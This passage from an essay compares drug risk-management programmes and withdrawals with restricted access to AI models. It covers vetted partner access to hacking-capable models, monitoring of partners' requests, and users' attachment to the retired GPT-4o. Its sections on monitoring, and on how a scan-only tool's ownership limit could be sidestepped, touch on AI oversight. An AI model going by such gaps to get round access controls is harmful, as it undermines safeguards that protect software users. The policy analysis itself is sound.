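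Suppose 100,000 people take a drug that seriously injures 1 in 1,000 of them, and 5,000 have no other treatment that works. Withdrawing the drug prevents about 100 injuries but leaves those 5,000 without an effective treatment. Limiting it to the 5,000 prevents about 95 injuries and keeps most of the benefit. If a test can identify the patients most likely to be injured, doctors can prevent some of the remaining five injuries.

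The argument fails if nobody can tell who the 5,000 are, or if everyone else can still get the drug. Regulators have run into both problems.

### How a restricted-access programme works

Not every US Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) restricts access. *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, an article by FDA staff for family doctors, counted about 75 programmes in late 2014, of which 36 only gave out information. The other 39 set conditions on prescribing or supply. FDA's *What's in a REMS?* describes the conditions the agency can choose from, and a strict programme combines them roughly like this:

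1. The doctor takes training on the risk, enrols in the programme and agrees to counsel and monitor patients.
2. The doctor explains the risk to the patient, who signs an agreement and joins a registry.
3. The patient has any test the programme requires, such as a blood count or a pregnancy test.
4. A certified pharmacy checks that the doctor and patient are enrolled and that the test is done. Only then does it supply the drug.
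5. The doctor repeats the tests during treatment, and the maker reports the results to the FDA.

Troglitazone's monthly liver tests weren't backed by a pharmacy check, so a pharmacist would fill the prescription whether or not anyone had done them. Under a strict REMS, a patient who misses the test doesn't get the drug, and neither does a patient who took the test but whose result is delayed.

### Natalizumab

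Natalizumab (Tysabri) is an infusion for multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease in which the immune system attacks the brain and spinal cord. The FDA approved it in November 2004 based on one year of trial data. The drug cut the yearly relapse rate by about 68 per cent compared with placebo, according to *Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk* (Temple, 2014), an account by a senior FDA official. The few older treatments reduced relapses much less.

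In February 2005 the FDA received reports that two patients in trials of natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis (MS) drug, had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that usually kills or severely disables. PML is caused by the JC virus, which most adults carry without harm. Natalizumab protects the brain from MS by keeping immune cells out, but this can leave the virus unchecked. Both patients had taken it for more than two years, alongside another MS drug. About 7,000 people had received at least one dose by then, but few had taken it for that long, so the risk might have risen as the others continued treatment. The maker, Biogen Idec, suspended sales and all trials.

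Biogen re-examined its trial patients and found one more case, bringing the total to three in about 3,000 people. That is a rate of about 1 in 1,000, but with so few cases the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 340.

An FDA advisory committee considered in March 2006 whether natalizumab should return to the market. Temple recalls "powerful personal testimony" from patients who knew that the drug could kill them and still wanted it back. All 12 members voted for its return, though Psychiatric Times reports that five opposed offering it as a first treatment. Patients know better than any regulator what living with MS is like, so their willingness to take the risk should count. But a hearing attracts people who want the drug, since patients who would refuse it have little reason to attend.

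Natalizumab went back on sale that June, and FDAnews (2006) reported that the agency expected further deaths. Patients could not take other immune drugs with it and generally had to have tried another treatment first. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* sets out the rules of the new programme, called TOUCH. Only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres could handle the drug. Each patient had a brain scan before starting, to help doctors tell PML from worsening MS later. Patients then had check-ups after three months, after six, and every six months thereafter.

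The FDA admitted at the time that no one could predict who would get PML, prevent it or cure it, so at first TOUCH could do little more than find cases early and count them. Russell Katz of the FDA's neurology division ended his slides on the programme, *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, with the question "Does it really help?", but he credited it with showing the infection rate in real time. That was more than the FDA had for rofecoxib, whose users it never registered.

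The rate turned out to be higher than the 2006 estimate. *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025) reports 401 cases by September 2013 and a worldwide rate of 3.43 per 1,000 patients by February 2024. Much of the increase probably came from patients staying on the drug longer. The committee had rightly worried about longer use, and it voted for the drug's return before the question was settled.

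Meanwhile Biogen developed a blood test for antibodies to the JC virus. The review by Glenn and colleagues gives these estimates of the risk, where a higher antibody index means more antibodies:

| Patient | Risk of PML |
| --- | --- |
| No antibodies to the virus | 1 in 10,000 |
| Antibodies, index below 1.5 | 1 in 5,882 |
| Index above 1.5 | 1 in 855 |
| Index above 1.5, after two to four years of treatment | 1 in 113 |

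The risk in the last group is nearly 90 times that in the first. A doctor can now give natalizumab to patients without antibodies, repeat the test about every six months, and plan a switch if the index rises. In 2006 the programme had to treat all these patients alike.

It is less clear how many infections the test has prevented. *Natalizumab-treated patients at high risk for PML persistently excrete JC polyomavirus* (Werner and Huang, 2016) found that infections fell only modestly over nearly four years of testing, although 84 per cent of cases in earlier studies had come from patients with an index above 1.5. Biogen staff replied in *Statistical analysis of PML incidences of natalizumab-treated patients from 2009 to 2016* (Campagnolo, Dong and colleagues, 2016). They fitted two straight lines to the infection rate and found that its rise slowed by more than half after September 2013, but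 said they could not establish why.

Both papers used a poor measure for this purpose. Werner and Huang divided all cases so far by all patients so far, and the Biogen analysis was similar. A patient infected in 2009 is counted permanently, so the figure would fall slowly even if new infections had stopped. But the figure was still rising in 2016, which suggests that many high-risk patients stayed on the drug. Some of them may have considered the risk and decided to continue.

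### What happened to patients who stopped natalizumab

Those patients had a reason to continue taking natalizumab. The suspension of February 2005 took trial patients off the drug all at once. *Disease activity return during natalizumab treatment interruption in patients with multiple sclerosis* (O'Connor, Goodman and colleagues, 2011) reports what happened to 1,866 of them over eight months. Relapses soon became more frequent and peaked between four and seven months after the interruption, whether or not patients had switched to another MS drug.

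A randomised trial called RESTORE later tested a planned break from treatment in 175 patients who had gone a year on natalizumab without a relapse (Fox, Cree and colleagues, 2014, *MS disease activity in RESTORE*). A quarter stayed on natalizumab, a quarter received placebo infusions, and half took another drug. Over the following 28 weeks, 19 per cent of the patients who stopped natalizumab relapsed, compared with 4 per cent of those who stayed on it. Brain scans showed renewed disease in 40 per cent of those who stopped and in none of those who stayed on. Biogen paid for the trial and stood to gain from the result, but the staff who read the scans did not know which treatment each patient was on.

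On these figures, if 1,000 stable patients stopped natalizumab, about 145 more of them would relapse within seven months. The 2006 estimate implied about one PML infection per 1,000 patients treated for a year or two. The two numbers can't be compared directly, because an infection is far worse than a relapse and many people recover from a relapse within weeks. But some relapses leave permanent damage. *Multiple Sclerosis Disease Activity and Disability Following Discontinuation of Natalizumab for Pregnancy* (Hellwig, Tokic and colleagues, 2022) covers 274 pregnancies, and more than 10 per cent of the women still had a meaningful disability from such relapses a year after giving birth.

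Researchers disagree about whether the disease comes back worse than before. O'Connor and colleagues found no such rebound, but their average over 1,866 people could easily hide a badly affected minority. *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* cites estimates that rebound occurs in 10 to 40 per cent of patients. *Quantification of γδ T cells and HLA-DR+ NK cells does not predict emergence of new contrast enhancing lesions* describes a separate trial in which patients stopped the drug after at least five stable years. The investigators ended recruitment on ethical grounds because so many of the first 15 patients had severe relapses.

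The case for keeping natalizumab has weakened in one respect since 2006, because doctors now have other drugs that work about as well with far less risk of PML. But NICE, which decides which treatments the health service in England pays for, widened access to natalizumab in December 2025, according to the MS Society's *NICE rethink widens access to natalizumab (Tysabri and Tyruko)* (2025). NICE also recommends regular antibody tests in its new guidance, as the MS Trust (2026) explains.

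### Alosetron and the charge of giving in

The case for bringing back alosetron (Lotronex) was weaker, because it treats irritable bowel syndrome in women, which can be miserable but isn't fatal. The FDA approved it in February 2000, and GlaxoSmithKline withdrew it nine months later, after five patients who had taken it died. Sidney Wolfe's *Testimony Concerning Alosetron (Lotronex)* cites 85 reports of ischaemic colitis, in which part of the bowel loses its blood supply, among an estimated 275,000 users. Wolfe ran the Health Research Group, which had petitioned for a ban.

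Patients then campaigned to get the drug back. They formed a Lotronex Action Group and argued that people with severe symptoms would accept more risk than regulators expected, as Patient Focused Medicines Development's *How patients’ voices can change drug approval* describes. In June 2002 the FDA allowed it back, but only for women with severe symptoms. The FDA had never before let a drug return after a safety withdrawal, according to BioCentury's *FDA finds a way for Lotronex* (2002).

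Critics had already accused the FDA of working for the industry. In the editorial *Lotronex and the FDA*, Horton (2001), the editor of *The Lancet*, called the agency's conduct "a fatal erosion of integrity". The Los Angeles Times' *British Medical Journal Blasts FDA on Lotronex* reported his view that industry funding and pressure from Congress had compromised the FDA. After the agency decided to bring the drug back, Moynihan (2002), in *Alosetron*, reported that senior members of its own advisory committee feared more deaths. But the FDA's Victor Raczkowski told reporters that there had been a lot of pressure against bringing the drug back, and that strong demand from patients had decided the matter.

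Patients did campaign for alosetron's return, so the company's efforts alone can't explain it. But the medical case was weak. Wolfe points out that in one trial alosetron relieved pain barely more than a placebo did. A few patients may benefit greatly even when the average benefit is small, but a restricted programme has to find those patients, and this one did so badly. Wolfe quotes the company's own data, which show that in roughly the first year a fifth of patients did not meet all the criteria for treatment. A fifth of the prescribing doctors had never enrolled in the programme, so pharmacies must have been filling their prescriptions anyway.

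Wolfe also argued that the programme had made alosetron no safer. It produced eight reports of colitis among 9,365 patients, or 0.85 per 1,000, compared with 0.31 per 1,000 before the withdrawal. That comparison is misleading because the programme surveyed patients, which nobody had done in 2000, and patients reported four of the eight cases. Without those four, the rate is 0.43 per 1,000, based on too few cases to distinguish it from 0.31. In a large trial where researchers looked for colitis properly, the rate was 5.5 per 1,000 over 24 weeks, so doctors in ordinary practice had evidently missed or failed to report most cases.

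The programme probably did reduce the total harm, mainly because so few people took the drug under it. About 275,000 people took alosetron in its nine months on the open market, and fewer than 10,000 in at least the first year after its return. Even if the drug was as dangerous for each patient as before, injuries would have fallen by more than 95 per cent. GlaxoSmithKline saw the low numbers as a problem and proposed loosening the rules. Wolfe called the proposal "ghoulish", but he too accepted that several thousand people might go on taking the drug, under the tighter rules for experimental treatments.

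### Ponatinib and thalidomide

Ponatinib (Iclusig), a leukaemia drug, returned to the US market much faster than natalizumab or alosetron. The FDA had approved it in December 2012. By October 2013 about a quarter of the patients in its main trial had suffered serious blood-vessel problems such as heart attacks and strokes, and on 31 October the maker, Ariad, suspended US sales at the FDA's request. Doctors could still apply to the FDA to use it for individual patients. On 20 December, 50 days later, the FDA allowed sales to resume for a narrower group, chiefly patients whose cancer had a mutation called T315I that made it resistant to every similar drug.

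Patients who need ponatinib are easy to identify because a laboratory can test for the T315I mutation, which is partly why the FDA could revise the limits on its use in seven weeks. Alosetron has no equivalent test, so the decision about whether a woman's bowel symptoms are severe enough for the drug depends on what she tells her doctor and how strict the doctor is.

Thalidomide took decades to return to the market. Its makers withdrew it from most markets in 1961 and 1962, after it caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy. A few years later, Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Jerusalem, found that it relieved a painful complication of leprosy. The FDA approved it for that use in 1998 and later for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

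The US programme for thalidomide requires a woman who could become pregnant to use contraception and show a negative pregnancy test before each supply, which lasts at most 28 days. Men have to use condoms, because the drug passes into semen. Brazil kept thalidomide for leprosy with looser controls, and doctors there kept finding babies with thalidomide malformations for decades. The difference suggests that the controls matter more than the intention behind them, though Brazil also had far more leprosy patients.

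Thalidomide is unusual among restricted drugs because its main danger is to a fetus rather than the patient. Unlike a person with MS, who can weigh the risk of PML and accept it, a fetus can't consent, so the rules leave little to the patient's judgement. Because the danger is to someone other than the user, thalidomide is also the closest drug precedent for an AI model that could help its users attack other people.

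### What the clozapine registry cost

Clozapine is the most effective drug for schizophrenia that other medicines have failed to control, but in a small share of patients it destroys the white blood cells that fight infection. Several countries withdrew or restricted it in the 1970s after deaths in Finland. The US approved it in 1989 with a "no blood, no drug" rule, as doctors called it, that required patients to have a blood test every week throughout treatment.

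The tests worked. Jose Alvir and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1993 that 73 of 11,555 patients had developed the blood disorder and only two had died of it. Nearly all the cases came in the first six months of treatment. From 1998 the FDA allowed less frequent tests after six months, but patients still needed at least one a month while they took the drug, and pharmacies could not dispense it without a result.

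Many patients who might have benefited from clozapine never got it. About a third of people with schizophrenia don't respond to other drugs, but only about one in 20 of those treated in the US receives clozapine. The registry doesn't explain the whole gap, since clozapine has other serious side effects and some patients refuse the blood tests. But doctors often cited the paperwork as a reason not to prescribe it. Until 2015 the rules also excluded many Black patients, whose white-cell counts are often naturally lower, which is harmless.

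The worst failure came in November 2021, when the makers moved the registry to a new contractor and every doctor and pharmacy had to certify again and re-enrol their patients. The new system locked people out and its telephone lines jammed. Someone who misses two days of clozapine has to start again on a very low dose and build it up slowly, and may become psychotic in the meantime. Within days the FDA announced that it would not act against pharmacists who supplied the drug without the registry's authorisation.

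That emergency waiver lasted for years and served as a test of going without the checks. In November 2024 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the programme was no longer needed for safe use. In February 2025 the agency stopped expecting doctors and pharmacies to take part, and it formally ended the programme that June. It concluded that the drug's benefits would outweigh its risks without the registry, and that ending the registry would reduce the burden on the health system and improve access. The label still carries the warning and recommends the blood tests.

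Perhaps the FDA could end the programme safely because 35 years of compulsory tests had made testing routine. But a rule that saves lives while a drug is poorly understood can do more harm than good once the drug is better understood, and the clozapine registry had no expiry date that would end it unless the FDA renewed it.

### AI models for approved users

Developers have applied restricted access mainly to models that are good at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that Claude Mythos Preview would go to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. In June, Anthropic added 150 organisations in fields such as power, water and healthcare,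 according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

In October Anthropic moved to three tiers of access, and security teams apply for the tier that fits their work. Anthropic limits a newer model to vetted organisations because of what it could do in biology as well as hacking (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*). Google took a similar step on 30 September, when it said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public for now (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

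In these cases the developers restricted the model from the start, so the public had not come to depend on it. This resembles thalidomide's US approval in 1998 more than natalizumab's return. Restricting a model from the start is also much easier than taking it away from people who already use it.

Anthropic restricted access to its June models by request as well as by user. Fable 5 passed risky questions to an older model, which the company said happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with advanced safety safeguards*. Drugs have no equivalent, because a pharmacist can't sell a tablet that works only for headaches. Filtering requests lets most people keep most of the product, as long as the filter works.

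### Who chooses the users

Anthropic and OpenAI decide which defenders get their strongest tools. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and OpenAI vets researchers for a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards. Anthropic declined to name the new members when it expanded Glasswing in June, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported. The secrecy may have been justified, since a published list would show attackers which organisations to steal from, but it also meant that any hospital Anthropic had turned down could not see who had been given access.

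Drug makers run their own registries, as Biogen did with TOUCH, the registry for natalizumab. But the FDA approved the rules, received regular reports and had to agree to changes. AI companies that decide who can use a model earn money from each user they admit, as GlaxoSmithKline did with alosetron, and no outside body has a right comparable to the FDA's to inspect their choices.

For a time after its June order, the US government decided which organisations could regain access to Mythos 5. It also asked OpenAI to limit a preview of GPT-5.6 to partners approved by officials, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Government selection removes the commercial motive but introduces political ones, and neither list had published criteria. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run work like Glasswing. If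 that body also handled appeals from rejected applicants, it would be better than leaving the choice to a company or the government.

### Checking what approved users do

An AI developer can watch its users far more closely than a drug maker can, because every request passes through its servers. But the requests are hard to interpret, because a defender testing a company's network sends much the same ones as an attacker. An outside summary of the technical report on Mythos Preview, also called *Project Glasswing*, states that the monitoring systems looked for misuse by approved partners but did not block anything. Blocking would have stopped the work the partners had joined to do.

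Each organisation also had to meet security requirements before it got the model, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026). These requirements reduce the chance of a thief using a partner's account, but they do less to prevent misuse by a dishonest employee.

A developer can restrict access to a model by offering a narrower service built on it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a tool that uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer can't question the model directly. Natalizumab has a similar protection, because patients receive it at an infusion centre and have nothing to take home and share. The tool's limit to a customer's own code is a weak point, since anyone can copy open-source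 code into an account and claim to own it.

Failures in access restrictions matter more for AI than for most drugs. If 1 per cent of natalizumab patients receive the drug in breach of the rules, roughly 1 per cent of patients face the extra risk. If each of 50 organisations has a 1 per cent chance a year of letting an attacker use a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does so is about 39 per cent. With 200 organisations, it is about 87 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is only illustrative, and a developer that spots the intruder can cut off the account within minutes. But one intruder could do a lot of damage in a weekend, so the scheme's safety depends on its most careless member and declines as more organisations are given access.

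Expanding access also benefits people outside the programme. When a partner repairs a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the update is safer. The best candidates for access are therefore those whose repairs protect the most people, whereas in a drug programme they are the patients who need the drug most. Anthropic expects other developers to catch up soon. If so, restricting access mostly gives defenders time, and its value depends on how many flaws they fix before attackers have an equally capable model.

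### Older models for paying customers

Developers also restrict access to models they are retiring, though usually by contract or payment. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users only, and later kept it running longer for businesses than for individual subscribers.

A developer could close a model to private conversation but keep it running for business tasks such as sorting invoices. This division makes sense for many businesses because the benefit and the risk fall on different groups. A firm that sorts invoices with an old model may need months to test a new one, while the people at risk of becoming infatuated with a chatbot are those who talk to it privately.

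Among the people who talked to GPT-4o every day, those who badly want a warm and agreeable companion back may largely be the same people it harms. Requiring a monthly subscription doesn't separate them from the people who can use it safely. Doctors prescribing natalizumab eventually had a blood test to identify patients at higher risk. A developer could check its logs for warning signs, such as delusions or talk of suicide, but it would have to read very private conversations, and nobody has shown that these signs predict who will come to harm.

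## What happens to users when the product disappears

The case for a phase-out, and much of the case for restricted access, depends on users being seriously harmed if they lose the product suddenly. If people can stop using a dangerous product overnight with little trouble, there is no good reason to keep supplying it for another three months.

Losing a product can harm users in four ways. Someone whose body has adapted to a drug may go into physical withdrawal when the supply stops. The illness the drug was controlling may return. Someone may lose a relationship or a daily routine built around the product. And some people will replace it with something worse. Extra notice helps with some of these harms more than others. A patient can taper off an opioid over several months, but a patient with high blood pressure needs a different tablet, and extra notice doesn't help once they have one.

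### Valsartan

In July 2018, drug makers and regulators in many countries recalled versions of valsartan, a common blood-pressure drug, after finding that they contained NDMA, a probable carcinogen. The recall gave researchers something close to a natural experiment, because whether patients lost their tablets depended on which factory had supplied the valsartan in them. When a doctor takes a patient off a drug, by contrast, the reason for stopping may also affect what happens to that patient next.

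Cynthia Jackevicius and colleagues studied the 2018 valsartan recall in a research letter in *Circulation*. They used four Ontario databases to follow 55,461 patients aged 65 or older from 18 months before the recall to six months after it, according to The Hospitalist's *ED visits for hypertension in month after the 2018 recall spiked 55%* (2019). The American College of Cardiology's *Study Examines Effect of Valsartan Recall* (2019) reports that within a month 73.8 per cent had switched to a related drug and 8.8 per cent to valsartan from an unaffected source. But after three months 10.7 per cent had still not filled a prescription for an alternative.

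Emergency visits for high blood pressure rose from 0.11 per cent of patients a month to 0.17 per cent, according to Healio's *ED visits spike, prescribing patterns change in wake of valsartan recall* (2019). This 55 per cent increase amounted to about 33 additional visits in a month among 55,461 patients. The rate then fell, and hospital admissions for high blood pressure did not change. Some of the patients who made emergency visits may have gone only for a new prescription, but the study could not determine this. Jackevicius pointed out that pharmacies knew which patients had the affected batches and could have swapped the tablets themselves.

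Emergency visits and admissions for strokes and mini-strokes also rose after the recall, by 6 and 8 per cent. But the rise was gradual, and the study had no comparison group of patients on unaffected drugs, so something other than the recall may explain it.

The 10.7 per cent is also hard to interpret without a comparison group, since some people stop taking their blood-pressure tablets in any three-month period. *Adherence, Switches, and Drug Spending After Angiotensin Receptor Blocker Recalls and Shortages* (Kim, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compared 13.8 million US users of valsartan and two related drugs that makers recalled later that year with 23.4 million users of similar drugs that stayed on sale. In the first three months, switching rose by 8.46 percentage points more among users of the recalled drugs, but the share of days on which they had medicine did not fall. However, people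 who gave up treatment altogether would not have lowered that share, because the researchers stopped following patients after the last day covered by one of the drugs they were tracking.

*A Retrospective Cohort Study of the 2018 Angiotensin Receptor Blocker Recalls* (Devine, Tadrous and colleagues, 2024) examined patients' health instead of their prescriptions. It compared 76,934 valsartan users with matched patients on unaffected drugs, and found a 22 per cent higher rate of cardiac events among the valsartan users in the six months after the recall. Cardiac events included heart attacks but also visits for high blood pressure, which may have been requests for a new prescription. Hospital and urgent-care visits of all kinds were only 2 per cent higher. Doctors also prescribe valsartan for heart failure, and matching may not have removed every difference between the groups.

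The cancer risk was small and built up slowly. *Hypertension trials update* cites a European Medicines Agency estimate that if 100,000 patients took the highest dose of the most contaminated product every day for six years, 22 more of them would develop liver cancer over their lifetimes. If the risk accumulated evenly, one more month of tablets would have caused 0.3 cancers per 100,000 patients. The rise in emergency visits in Ontario was equivalent to 60 per 100,000 in the first month. A cancer is much worse than an emergency visit, but the difference between the two rates is large enough that nobody should have stopped their tablets before they had a replacement. Kim and colleagues note that the FDA gave patients this advice. Regulators could remove the contaminated stock from shelves at once and still let each patient switch safely.

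### Voxelotor

Pfizer withdrew voxelotor (Oxbryta), a drug for sickle cell disease, from every market on 25 September 2024, with no phase-out. In sickle cell disease, red blood cells stiffen and block blood vessels, causing painful crises that can be fatal. Regulators had approved voxelotor because it raised haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2025) records that 51.1 per cent of patients on the standard dose responded, compared with 6.5 per cent on placebo. But the Sickle Cell Disease Association of America's *MARAC Statement* (2024) reports that in a later trial in children at high risk of stroke, eight died on voxelotor and two in the comparison group.

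The day after the announcement, the FDA (2024) told clinicians to stop prescribing the drug. The Hospitalist reported that an alliance of sickle cell centres urged patients not to stop taking it abruptly and to work out a tapering plan with their doctors. If clinicians followed the FDA's advice, patients could taper only if they had enough tablets left at home.

What happened to patients after voxelotor was withdrawn depends on which ones one looks at. ReachMD's *Voxelotor Withdrawal and Its Impact on Sickle Cell Crisis* (2025) describes 11 adults who had taken the drug for nearly four years on average. Eight had a crisis after stopping, half of them within five days, and one needed a ventilator. The three who had no crisis had either taken voxelotor for less time or tapered more slowly. If a typical patient has three crises a year, the chance of one in any given five days is about 4 per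 cent, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation. But doctors are more likely to write up patients when something has gone wrong.

At a clinic in Chicago, 32 adults were taking voxelotor when Pfizer withdrew it, and all but three tapered over two weeks. Their haemoglobin fell from 8.2 to 7.7 grams per decilitre. From the six months before the withdrawal to the six months after, emergency visits rose from 7 to 10 and hospital admissions stayed at 15, no more change than one would expect by chance. This fits the idea that a short taper prevents the worst of the rebound, but nobody randomly assigned patients to taper or stop at once, and both groups were very small.

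The largest analysis suggests the opposite. Woodward and Druet, in *Rare Disease Spotlight*, used insurance and medical records held by their employer, the data company Komodo Health, to follow more than 4,400 patients. In the six months after the withdrawal, crises fell by 37 per cent and hospital admissions by 29 per cent, even though 41 per cent of patients did not switch to any other treatment. If these figures are right, most patients were better off without voxelotor, which would support Pfizer's reason for withdrawing it.

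However, the analysis has no comparison group, and the article dates the withdrawal to December 2024, more than two months late. If the calculation used that date, the "before" period would include the weeks just after patients lost the drug. Any crises caused by stopping voxelotor in those weeks would then count as crises on the drug, and the later fall in crises would look bigger than it was.

Both findings could still be true if patients had a burst of crises in the first week and fewer than usual over the following months. That would justify letting people keep enough tablets for a two-week taper, but not months of further sales. A short taper would help less with a drug like natalizumab, where relapses peaked four to seven months after patients stopped.

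### Stopping opioids

Long-term use of opioid painkillers produces physical dependence. A person who stops suddenly may have vomiting, cramps, sleeplessness and severe pain. They also lose their tolerance, so their old dose can kill them, whether they take the same drug or a similar one bought on the street.

In a 2020 *BMJ* paper, Elizabeth Oliva and colleagues studied 1.39 million US veterans who had received opioid prescriptions, of whom 2,887 died of an overdose or suicide. Patients who stopped treatment died of these causes at a higher rate than those who continued, and the difference grew with the length of treatment. The rate was 1.67 times as high among people treated for 30 days or less and 6.77 times as high among those treated for more than 400 days. Death rates rose soon after treatment ended and fell over the next three to twelve months.

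In a 2021 *JAMA* study, Alicia Agnoli and colleagues followed 113,618 US patients on stable, fairly high opioid doses and counted a cut of at least 15 per cent as a taper. Patients had 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal episodes per 100 person-years after a taper, compared with 5.5 without one. Mental health crises such as suicide attempts occurred at 7.6 per 100 person-years after a taper, compared with 3.3 without one. Both were more common when doses were cut faster.

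Neither study shows that stopping caused all this harm. A doctor may stop prescribing because a patient has started drinking, asked for early refills or talked about suicide, and that patient was already more likely to die. Suppose 10 per cent of patients are at high risk, with ten times the death rate of the rest, and stopping opioids has no effect on anyone. If doctors stop treatment for 60 per cent of the high-risk patients and 20 per cent of the others, the patients who stopped will die at 2.2 times the rate of those who continued. Such confounding could produce much of the difference Agnoli's team found.

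Confounding would not easily explain Oliva's highest figure, because in the same example the ratio would reach only 4.2 even if doctors took every high-risk patient off opioids. Both teams also adjusted for diagnoses in the medical records, which removes some of the confounding, though records rarely include everything that worried the doctor.

In a 2022 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Marc Larochelle and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by studying patients with no sign of opioid misuse and analysing their records as though they had come from a trial. Over 11 months, 1.10 per cent of patients whose doctors tapered their opioid dose had an overdose or a suicidal event, compared with 0.96 per cent of those whose dose stayed the same. The estimate for patients who stopped abruptly was higher, but the study had too few of them to be sure. The harm from tapering may therefore be real but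 far smaller than the earlier ratios suggest.

That is still enough to rule out overnight removal of a drug that the body depends on. In 2019 the FDA warned doctors against suddenly stopping opioids in dependent patients, after reports of serious withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicide. These studies concern decisions about individual patients, who could at least look for another prescriber. A market withdrawal would affect every patient at once, including those who had been doing well.

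### OxyContin and heroin

People who lose a drug may also turn to a deadlier one. In August 2010, Purdue Pharma replaced its opioid painkiller OxyContin with a version that was much harder to crush or dissolve. Patients who swallowed the new tablets as directed got the same medicine, but for people who had been snorting or injecting OxyContin, the change was like having the drug suddenly pulled from the market.

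Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula (2018) compared US states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the change. Heroin deaths rose most where misuse had been most common, as would be expected if the new tablets pushed people towards heroin. The economists attributed a substantial share of the later rise in heroin deaths to the new tablets, up to 80 per cent in the working-paper version.

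William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power (2019) also used the timing. They found that opioid use stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began to climb the next month, faster in places where heroin had been easier to get. They estimated that the new tablets did not reduce combined opioid and heroin deaths, because each opioid death they prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

Heroin was also becoming cheaper and easier to find in these years, and states with a lot of OxyContin misuse may have been more exposed to that. But a general rise in supply would not explain why the change began within a month of the new tablets' release. A better objection is that the studies follow people who were already misusing opioids. The harder tablets may have kept others from starting, and that benefit would take years to appear.

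Most substitutes for co-proxamol were less deadly than the drug itself, but the nearest substitute for crushed OxyContin was a street drug of unknown strength. More notice probably would not have helped people who were addicted, but easy access to methadone or buprenorphine, which treat opioid addiction, might have. Before a product is withdrawn, a regulator therefore has to ask what users will take instead and make the safer choice easy to get.

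### What users wrote about losing GPT-4o

As far as anyone knows, an AI model can't cause physical withdrawal the way opioids can. Most of the research on losing a model concerns users' attachment, and most of it uses posts about GPT-4o on the social network X.

For *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), Naito collected 150 posts from the first 48 hours after OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025. Over 90 per cent came from X, and about half were in Japanese and half in English. Naito sorted them into six categories, using GPT-5, the replacement that many of the posters were complaining about, as a second coder. Their classifications matched on 82 per cent of posts. Attachment appeared in 78 per cent of the Japanese posts and 38 per cent of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to a cultural difference in how people see themselves in relation to others. The gap could also reflect who posts on X in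 each country, or the jokes and memes that filled much of the English sample.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, gathered all 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025, which came from 381 accounts. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o, as a friend or a source of comfort, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or creative projects. Some posters had named their version of the model, and one wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui".

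Lai also argues that being denied a choice turned private complaints into a protest about users' rights. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", 52 per cent also made claims about rights, compared with 15 per cent of posts with milder language or none. But 31 posts is a small sample, and someone who writes that a company forced a change on them is already close to making a claim about rights.

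*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) is a much larger study, covering 61,846 original posts with the same hashtag from 6,270 accounts, in 38 languages, between August 2025 and March 2026. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, did the main coding. About 23,000 posts gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37 per cent cited trust or an ongoing relationship, the most common reason, and 28 per cent said that nothing else was an adequate replacement. Only 11 per cent mentioned personal support or a shared history of working together. These percentages are provisional because a human researcher and a panel of five AI models agreed only moderately about most of the reasons in a test sample of 200 posts, and Wu had not yet run the same checks on the rest of the coding.

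Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement in February 2026, which OpenAI had announced 15 days ahead, rather than in August 2025, when OpenAI gave no warning. So two weeks' notice does not seem to have calmed people much. The comparison is rough, because the movement had six months to organise before February, and OpenAI backed down within days in August, which left people less to post about.

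Users were also upset by interventions that left the model available. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could move a sensitive conversation to a different model even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Of the posts in Wu's collection that made a specific demand, about a fifth objected to this or similar interventions. A developer that keeps a risky model available but changes how it behaves may therefore cause some of the same distress as one that removes it.

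### Why posts can't show how common the harm was

Posts on X can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, because they don't show how many people were harmed or how many were exposed. OpenAI's 0.1 per cent figure could mean 800,000 daily users of GPT-4o or about 40,000, so Wu's 6,270 accounts would be either 0.8 or 16 per cent of them. Knowing the right number would not help much, because some posters may have been supporters who rarely used the model, and most users who missed it never posted.

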